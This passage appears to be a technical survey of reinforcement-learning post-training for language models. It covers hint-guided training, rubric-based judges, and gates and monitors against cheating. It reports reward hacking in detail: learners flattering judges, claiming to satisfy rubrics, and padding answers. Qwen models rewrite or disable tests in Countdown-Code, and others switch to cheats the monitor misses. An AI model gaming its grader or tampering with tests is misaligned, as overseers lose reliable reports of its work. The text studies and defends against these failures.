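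The same holds on average for whole answers. If the learner's success rate is p without the hint and q with the hint, the correction multiplies successes by p/q and failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q). For p = 0.02 and q = 0.5, these factors are 0.04 and 1.96.

An exact correction gives, on average, the same update as training without hints, and that update shrinks towards zero as p does. Hints can then make the update less noisy by producing rare successes more often, but they cannot change its average. Agrawal and colleagues apply the ratio word by word and clip it, which only approximates the exact correction, and some of the benefit may come from this difference.

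Long hints also make the correction less reliable. If one word of a hint can change the logarithm of the next word's probability by at most η, n words can change the ratio by a factor of up to e^(nη). With η = 0.05, the worst case is a factor of 2.7 for 20 words and about 22,000 for 200. The paper therefore recommends the shortest hint that produces a success.

The researchers' main test used 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The hints were the openings of reference solutions, cut as short as possible. The learner averaged 31.7 per cent on a single attempt across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.8 for plain GRPO and 30.3 for POPE, the best of the methods that leave the hint in the prompt. Written hints gave smaller and less consistent gains than partial solutions. Across five benchmarks, written hints fixed before training left the average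 slightly below plain GRPO, while those that adapted to the learner raised it by about 1.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues had already tried the same corrected ratio in Scaf-GRPO, with the opposite result. The corrected ratio scored 47.3 per cent, better than plain GRPO but below the 50.9 per cent they got by leaving the hint in. With the correction, many more words also fell outside the clipping range. The two experiments differ in the learner, the data and the form of the hints. Scaf-GRPO also inserts one hinted answer into a group of unhinted failures, whereas Off-Context GRPO uses whole groups of hinted answers. It is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

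Developers can also treat the hint as absent and make no correction. Song and colleagues did this with critique-guided revisions because the correction had made their training unstable, but when Agrawal and colleagues left the correction out, the gradients grew very large and the reward collapsed. HINT also computes the gradient for the bare question, but multiplies the update by a score that falls when many words leave the clipping range or when the ratios vary widely. Adding this score raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.1 to 42.9 per cent, so most of the 3-point gain over GRPO came from the hints.

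Distillation, as in the method of Hübotter and colleagues, avoids the mismatch because the learner answers the bare question and only the model that scores its words sees the hint. But those scores are less reliable on the problems where planners are most useful, because the learner's answers there are nearly all wrong, and the CriticOPD study found that a teacher's word-by-word predictions become unreliable after a mistake.

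### How far learners depend on hints

QuestA, an earlier method, puts the first half of the reference solution into the prompt. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained two Qwen3 base models this way and then tested them on the questions they had been trained on. They measured pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. Without the hint, pass@8 fell by 27.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter one.

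This drop overstates the harm. Half a solution makes a question easier for any model, including one that never trained with hints, so a gap would exist anyway. Scores on new questions without hints are more informative:

| Pass@8 without hints | Plain GRPO | QuestA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, competition mathematics | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, other benchmarks | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, competition mathematics | 50.5% | 49.9% |
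| Qwen3-4B-Base, other benchmarks | 66.9% | 67.2% |

QuestA's large advantage during training thus became a small loss on competition mathematics. Its higher average on the other two benchmarks comes entirely from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. On Minerva, which tests quantitative reasoning, both Qwen3 models scored lower with QuestA than with GRPO. With two Llama models, QuestA slightly beat GRPO on competition mathematics. The learners could still solve problems without hints, but they kept little of the gains they had shown with hints during training.

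Le and colleagues tried to keep more of it with ASH, a method that trains on each question with and without a hint. This reduced the drops to 21.3 and 8.1 points. ASH also trains a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations at one layer. Training adjusts the vector to make the answers the learner wrote with a hint more probable without one. Using the vector at test time in place of the hint recovered about half of the remaining drop.

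On competition mathematics, learners trained with ASH scored 39.5 and 55.8 per cent. With the vector switched off, the same learners scored 35.7 and 51.3 per cent, almost the same as plain GRPO. Nearly all the benefit of the hints was therefore stored in the vector rather than in the learners' weights.

Other results suggest that dependence on hints varies with how training uses them. Zhang and colleagues trained models for 300 steps with Scaf-GRPO and counted the problems that each model first solved only with a hint and later solved alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 2,670 such problems, while under plain GRPO it went from complete failure to success on 1,123. The counts for the 7-billion-parameter model were much closer, at 483 with Scaf-GRPO and 434 with plain GRPO. Scaf-GRPO gives hints only after the learner fails and starts with vague ones, whereas QuestA supplies half the solution.

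### A critic that filters plans

Hints written from an answer key are unlikely to be badly wrong, but a planner that has only the question can easily suggest a poor strategy, which the learner may then follow. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a critic between the planner and the learner. One language model plays four roles under different instructions: a challenger invents problems, a planner writes a plan, a solver answers, and a critic scores the problems and plans from 1 to 10. The software rescales a score s to (s − 1)/9 and passes the plan to the solver only if the result is at least 0.3, so a plan that scores 4 passes and one that scores 3 does not. If the plan is rejected, the solver works from the question alone. The filter controls what the solver reads, not whether its weights are updated.

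All four roles train together because they share the same weights, so SAGE has no frozen supervisor. Their rewards differ considerably:

- The challenger earns reward for well-formed problems that the solver often fails.
- Half of the planner's reward is the critic's score for the plan, and the other half is for correct formatting.
- The solver's reward is 60 per cent correctness, as determined by an answer key or tests, 20 per cent plan score and 20 per cent formatting.
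- The critic's reward depends only on formatting.

The planner's reward does not depend directly on whether the plan helped the solver. The critic is not rewarded for accurate scores either, although its scores shift as training the other roles changes the shared weights. The planner could therefore learn to write plans that the critic scores highly but the solver cannot use. The threshold would not detect this, since it relies on the same scores.

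Starting from about 500 example problems, SAGE raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over nine mathematics and programming benchmarks from 47.6 to 50.1 per cent. Absolute Zero, an earlier method in which a model invents its own problems, reached 49.6 per cent. On Qwen3-4B-Base the average rose only from 55.7 to 55.9. These comparisons test all four roles at once, so they do not show how much filtering the plans contributed.

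### Planning a whole training run

A planner can also adjust the training run itself. In Interactive Training 2 (July 2026), a language model plans the settings for a round of training, responds to live metrics during the round, and then records lessons for the next one. The settings might include the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, or the mixture of training problems. If the loss suddenly rose, for example, the planner might halve the learning rate and record that the original value had been too high.

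This planner doesn't need to add anything to the learner's prompt, so the learner doesn't lose a hint at test time that it had in training. The planner's written lessons also let it adapt from round to round even if its weights never change, which a fixed hint writer cannot do.

A run-level planner, however, gets much poorer feedback than Scaf-GRPO. In Scaf-GRPO, one attempt shows whether a hint worked, and the test is repeated on thousands of problems. A run-level planner gets one outcome per round, and several settings may have changed at once. If the loss falls after a change to the learning rate, the cause may be the change, an easier batch of problems or chance. If the planner draws the wrong conclusion, the mistake can affect every later round.

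### Narrower exploration

A typical risk of using a planner is that the learner explores a narrower range of solutions. The coat problem can be solved in fewer steps than the hints use, by multiplying 80 by 1.25 and by 0.75 to get $75, but a learner that always reads "Find the price after the increase" will seldom try this. In Scaf-GRPO, the hinted answer is also the only one in its group with a positive advantage, so the update reinforces only the planner's method. Similarly, a planner that guides a whole run could draw a lesson from one bad round and not retry a setting that would work later.

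The most direct measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared average entropy, a measure of how evenly the learner spreads its probability over possible next words. Under BREAD, which supplies part of a reference solution, entropy was 0.183 on ordinary rollouts and 0.128 on hinted ones. Under HINT, which supplies a one-sentence hint, the corresponding figures were 0.198 and 0.188. Plain GRPO had an entropy of 0.143. Partial solutions narrowed the learner's answers considerably, while one-sentence hints barely narrowed them. But entropy also rises when a learner varies only its wording, so it is a rough guide to how many different methods the learner tries.

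Success over many attempts is another indication, because a learner with a wider range of approaches should eventually solve more problems. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per question. Compared with plain GRPO, NuRL's own hints raised the share of questions solved from 86.4 to 94.0 per cent on a test of reasoning about dates and from 63.6 to 69.7 per cent on GPQA. They made no difference on MATH500, where the untrained model already reached 96.4 per cent. Some of the successes on GPQA may be lucky guesses, because the test is multiple-choice.

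On OmniMath, a set of olympiad-level problems, Off-Context GRPO, which uses partial solutions as hints, raised accuracy on a single attempt from 22.0 to 24.3 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 45.9 to 44.3 per cent. The other three hint-based methods compared showed the same pattern, with smaller drops in the share solved within 16 attempts. The differences are close to the variation between runs, and on the other two benchmarks the share solved within 16 attempts rose.

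Entropy and repeated attempts cannot show whether a learner has stopped using a particular method, such as the direct multiplication in the coat problem. Testing this would mean sorting correct solutions by method and comparing learners trained with and without the planner.

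## Scores from a fixed judge and how learners exploit them

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no answer key that a program can check them against. To score such answers, developers often give a language model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have it decide which criteria an answer meets.

### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of the reward. The judge sets g_k to 1 if criterion k holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. A criterion with a positive weight w_k describes something the answer should contain, and one with a negative weight describes a fault. The reward is

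R = [ Σ w_k · g_k (positive criteria) + Σ |w_k| · (1 − g_k) (negative criteria) ] / Σ |w_k| (all criteria)

It always lies between 0 and 1. GRPO then standardises it within the group, as it does with any other reward.

Suppose the question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. The first three criteria below paraphrase a real rubric in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The fourth is an invented example of a fault. (Warm pure water has a pH below 7 but is still neutral.)

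- +10: says that pure water does not always have a pH of 7, because the value depends on temperature
- +9: mentions that the auto-ionisation of water absorbs heat
- +4: notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement
- −7: claims that warm pure water is acidic

The weights add up to 30 points. The learner writes four answers:

| Answer | What it does | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after one false verdict |
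|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meets the first two criteria, avoids the fault | 26/30 = 0.87 | +1.28 | +0.80 |
| B | Meets the first and third, avoids the fault | 21/30 = 0.70 | +0.43 | +0.04 |
| C | Meets only the first, avoids the fault | 17/30 = 0.57 | −0.26 | +0.80 |
| D | Meets only the first, commits the fault | 10/30 = 0.33 | −1.45 | −1.65 |

In the last column, answer C mentions auto-ionisation without saying that it absorbs heat, but the judge wrongly marks the second criterion as satisfied. C's reward rises to 0.87, so training reinforces it as strongly as A. The error also reduces A's advantage by more than a third and nearly eliminates B's.

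An error that adds the same amount to every score in the group has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. Random errors also do relatively little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, considers a judge that accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ₋, regardless of what else the answers contain. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, 60 per cent of the difference remains, so the learner still improves in the right direction, but more slowly.

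### Why a fixed judge is exploitable

Errors do more harm when they depend on something the learner can control. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

J(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + bias(y) + noise

The bias in the judge's score depends on features of the text, such as flattery or a particular layout, while the noise is unrelated to the text. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

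Noise in the judge's scores sometimes gives a poor answer a high score, and training then reinforces that answer. Similar answers get low scores just as often, so these updates largely cancel out over many steps. Updates from a bias add up because it favours the same feature every time. Suppose GRPO compares four equally good answers that deserve 0.4 each, but the judge gives one a bonus of 0.1 for calling itself comprehensive. That answer's advantage is +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Real differences in quality dilute this effect, so a small bias probably matters more once the learner's answers have become about equally good.

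A frozen judge keeps its bias for the whole run. Many rubrics also repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learner can satisfy such a criterion on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer's content.

Judges have biases of this kind before training starts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

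A judge's bias is dangerous only if the learner can produce the feature the judge favours and gets a higher reward for doing so. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes learners trained with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the trigger "python" lowered accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When the trigger worked only 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50 per cent, the learner no longer used the trigger, presumably because solving the problem brought a higher reward.

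### The overoptimisation law of 2022

The decline in true quality under continued training is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it for learned reward models, before rubric judges were common. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised learners against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed

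R_gold(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained learner and its starting point. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak comes at d ≈ 7.4, and the score is back to its starting value at d ≈ 20. When the researchers instead picked the best of n answers by proxy score, the law was d · (α − β · d). For larger proxy models trained against with reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

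The study also explains why noise alone is unlikely to cause the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. With equal variances, this is half a point. True quality then rises more slowly than the proxy, but it does not fall.

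### Comparing proxy and reference rewards

Outside such artificial set-ups, researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they score the same answers twice. The proxy reward comes from the training judge, and the reference reward comes from a more trusted judge that has no influence on training.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the learner's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude (the reference score) peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

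A constant bias in either judge cannot make the proxy and reference scores move in opposite directions. Suppose the proxy judge always scores 30 points above true quality and the reference judge always scores 5 points below it. If true quality rises from 40 to 50, the proxy score rises from 70 to 80 and the reference score from 35 to 45. The gap stays at 35 points, so the two scores rise and fall together. They can move in opposite directions only if at least one judge's error changes as the learner's answers change.

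The changing error is usually the proxy's, because the learner trains against it, but the curves alone do not prove this. For example, a reference judge that penalized long answers too heavily would lower its scores as the answers grew, even if their content improved. The researchers therefore examined answers from late in training. These consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On science, all of them reached the length limit. This supports the view that the learner was exploiting the proxy.

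### Changing only the judge

To isolate the judge's effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the prompts, rubrics and training settings the same. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed the reference panel.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. This estimate is conservative because the rejection must be unanimous.

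| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. Larger learners did not avoid the problem, since models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also support the panel's verdict. The learner trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

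The false credits came from three kinds of error, in roughly equal shares. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Answer C in the pH example benefits from the last kind of error. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the panel can also be wrong.

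### Which biases learners find

Natural judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a learner is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they add a known bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and this score serves as the reference. A second judge only checks for a chosen feature, and the software adds 0.5 to the reward when the feature is present.

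They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks with four biases, which favoured specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They counted hacking as having begun once both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature had passed set thresholds. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps.

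| Task and bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no added bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical, no added bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical, specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
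| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The learner did not exploit blessings on the instruction tasks or the fixed format on the medical ones, perhaps because it rarely produced these features by chance. In the other six runs, the learner tended to start exploiting the feature earlier when it often appeared in good answers. In that case, training for quality also makes the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship.

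Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks but did the most damage, leaving the learner's scores well below the untrained model's 31.7 and 42.8. A short test run could therefore miss the most harmful bias. The fixed format spread unusually slowly after the learner found it. Even when asked to, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

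### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

Self-praise also appears without an artificial bonus. *OPD Before RL* compares two ways of preparing a learner for rubric training on science questions. One learner imitated complete answers from a larger teacher that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The other trained by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on them. Both then trained with reinforcement learning against the same fixed judge, Qwen3-32B.

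After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the first learner's answers for mentioning the rubric or saying they were correct, compared with 1.7 per cent of the second's. One answer to a physics problem claimed to include the full derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long. It got full marks, while an answer that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

The researchers then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for mere claims and to quote the text that supported each verdict on content. Unflagged answers kept their scores.

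| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching the teacher's next-word probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The same judge could withhold credit for these claims once its instructions described the problem. The difference between the learners suggests that the first picked up the phrases from its teacher and that reinforcement learning then made them more common. Regrading may understate the hacking, because any trick the keyword search missed kept its full score.

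A different form of hacking appeared in a separate run, where the teacher still saw the rubric but was not told to maximise the score. The learner, which imitated the teacher's answers, began to write outlines such as "Provide a quantitative example" instead of answering the question. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6 per cent of the learner's answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

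False credit can also remove the training signal. At step 600 of the first learner's run, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2 per cent of groups. Because the scores within each of those groups were equal, GRPO could not use the rubric to favour the best answer.

### Using a stronger judge

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate judge, and the panel experiment shows that this helps. Letting the judge reason before it scores also helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges based on Qwen3-1.7B, with the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the reference. Learners trained with non-reasoning judges ended with very low reference scores. Those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less, but still declined.

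A large model can still be an unreliable judge. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of these answers on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly cannot detect faults that the rubric does not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained on medical rubrics under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

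The weighting of the criteria may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

### Rubric Dropout

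Rubric Dropout makes the judge's rewards less predictable rather than improving the judge. At each training step, it ignores a random fraction f of the rubric's criteria. It ignores the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Before standardisation, criterion k contributes w_k · δ_k to an answer's advantage, where δ_k is the difference between the answer's verdict and the group's average verdict. If the software drops each criterion independently with probability f, the expected total is (1 − f) times the original, and its variance is

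f · (1 − f) · Σ w_k² · δ_k²

Suppose one answer gets an advantage of 4 from a single criterion, and another gets 1 from each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Tricks that exploit one criterion therefore get a noisier signal than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The example also suggests a limit, because the bias toward such tricks still points in the same direction on average.

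They measured the reference score at its peak and as an average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped, Qwen3-8B | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. On science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when the software dropped half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Within each domain, every peak is higher than every late average, so a team with a trusted reference judge would do better to keep the checkpoint from the peak. Dropout is more useful to a team that can't tell where the peak is.

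The fraction dropped also matters. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria lowered the late average by half a point compared with no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, lowered it to 27.0 per cent.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and the software drops each independently with probability 0.5, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both disappear half the time. It raised reference scores further in both domains and at all three model sizes, but it cannot add a criterion missing from the rubric.

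### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, which looks for missing or vague criteria in a rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but contains a serious fault. If a separate quality judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The software accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the change. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

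If a rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. Learners trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models.

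The evidence that this prevents hacking is indirect. The learners kept their lead when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting, two common ways of inflating a score, but the researchers did not track proxy and reference rewards during training. The attacker can miss tricks that a learner would find over thousands of steps. If the quality judge marks a valid answer as faulty, the revised rubric may penalise good answers.

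### Updating rubrics during training

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric while the learner trains, so it can respond to tricks nobody anticipated. First, GPT-4.1 writes a good reference answer, or anchor, for each prompt. During training, a judge compares the learner's highest-scoring answer with the anchor, because a trick that works is most likely to appear there. If the judge finds hacking, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds one that forbids the trick. Otherwise, it writes a sharper criterion based on the most important difference between the two answers.

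Breaking one of the added prohibitions sets the whole reward to zero:

R_veto = R · Π s_r

where s_r is 1 if the answer respects prohibition r and 0 if it breaks it. Under a weighted average, the learner could make up for a violation by doing well on other criteria. In one case, a user had asked for a sports broadcast script and the learner returned Python code, which satisfied a criterion that asked only for "a script". CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

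With a fixed rubric, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's answers that beat the anchors peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, this win rate continued to improve over the full 300 steps and reached 47 per cent. It might still decline in a longer run, since the medical run with GPT-4o-mini peaked only around step 240 and hacking through self-praise in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to begin.

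The method depends on good anchors. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1 per cent of the judge's decisions about hacking when it could see an anchor, but with only 67.1 per cent when it could not. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, a version that repaired hacks without anchors scored 77.4, while an unchanged rubric scored 81.2. Bad repairs can do more harm than leaving the rubric unchanged, and the veto adds to that harm because one mistaken prohibition gives a good answer a reward of zero.

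CARE updates the criteria but not the judge's weights. The same fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the answers and decides whether they exploit the rubric, so if it fails to recognize an exploit when scoring, it can also miss that exploit during the repair step.

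## Gates that decide which data and updates are accepted

A judge's score determines how strongly an answer changes the learner. A gate makes a simpler decision, which is whether something may change the learner at all. (SAGE's filter on plans is not a gate in this sense.) Developers can place a gate at three points:

| Gate on | What goes in | What decides | Cost of accepting something bad | Cost of rejecting something good |
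|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | A possible training example | A check before training | The learner imitates it, and later training can amplify it | Usually one example fewer |
| Parameters | A rollout and its gradient | A monitor during training | Misbehaviour enters the weights that developers keep | The developers later delete what the learner gained from it |
| Whole updates | A new version of the system | A comparison with an earlier version | Later updates build on the damage | The system loses an improvement |

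### Filtering examples before training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could identify every cheat. The learner gets a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and must combine them into a target, such as 98, using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers withheld from training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. The learner can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test or changing the target.

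The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini as training examples and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. The gate could not have filtered them out, because a cheat in this task is defined as an answer that earns the proxy reward without solving the problem.

The learners rarely cheated after fine-tuning on these examples, but many began to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on over 96 per cent of problems, nearly always by disabling the test, although it had not learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same examples and hardly cheated, so the damage from a bad example depends on the learner.

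The effect of bad examples also depends on their share of the data. In sets of 2,000 examples, the researchers replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent with cheats. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 per cent with the smallest share and at 45 to 52 per cent with the larger ones. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80 per cent with all three shares, but rose later when the share was smaller.

Khalifa and colleagues then compared ways of preventing this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed every cheat before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. When they left the cheats in the data but lowered the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, cheating fell below 20 per cent in all three cases and the true reward kept improving. Instructions not to alter the test also reduced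 cheating, but the stricter version cut the true reward to zero.

Under a penalty of this kind, a cheat still gets a higher reward than an honest failure. If one of four answers is a cheat with a reward of 0.25 and the other three are honest failures with rewards of 0, standard GRPO rescales the rewards and reinforces the cheat as strongly as if its reward had been 1. The penalty discourages cheating only in groups that also contain an honest success.

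Filtering needs a reliable correctness check only once, on a fixed set of examples, while a penalty needs a detector that runs on every rollout. In Countdown-Code, a simple file comparison was enough because every cheat edits a file. Both methods therefore used nearly perfect information about cheating, which developers seldom have.

### Choosing which parameters an example may change

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same task to study a monitor that flagged every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, Qwen3-8B stopped replacing the test. On about 26 per cent of problems, it instead removed the part of the test that checks whether each number is used once, which the monitor did not flag.

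Their alternative, GRAFT, keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. It freezes the original model and adds two adapters, small sets of new weights called RETAIN and FORGET. Each training step works as follows:

1. The learner answers with both adapters switched on, and the flawed reward function scores the answers as usual.
2. The monitor flags some of the answers.
3. An unflagged answer updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only FORGET, with its gradient doubled.
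4. The learner also practises a separate task, on which it cannot cheat, with only RETAIN switched on and updated.

After training, the developers remove FORGET and deploy the model with RETAIN alone. The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to RETAIN. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would get a weaker push than other behaviour, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

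GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags one of the two successes. The usual baseline of 0.5 would give the three unflagged answers advantages of +1, −1 and −1, so RETAIN would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT instead uses the mean of the unflagged rewards, 1/3, as the baseline, but still divides by the standard deviation of all four, 0.5. The unflagged advantages become +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which sum to zero. The flagged success also gets +1.33, but this affects only FORGET.

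With FORGET removed, the learner cheated on 1.6 per cent of problems, compared with 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it solved 79.2 per cent of problems, up from 60.2 per cent and about as many as with the best other methods. When the researchers let every answer update both adapters and then removed one, the learner solved about as many problems but cheated on roughly 22 per cent. Removing an adapter is therefore not enough unless the monitor's verdict directs the updates.

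During training, the model with both adapters replaced the test on up to 38 per cent of problems. Since that cheat already earned the full reward, the learner had little to gain from finding one that the monitor would miss. Ward and colleagues suggest that FORGET may also absorb part of what the learner picks up from unflagged cheats, but their evidence for this is weak.

They also trained a much smaller model on six simple tasks. In one, the learner answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and got an undeserved bonus for using the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the learner consistently used "indeed". GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method across the six tasks, though a penalty often led to better performance on the intended task. In these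 experiments the researchers did penalise flagged answers when they trained RETAIN alone, so the reward still depended partly on the monitor's verdict.

A larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. The monitor identified only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent of them. Without this instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run.

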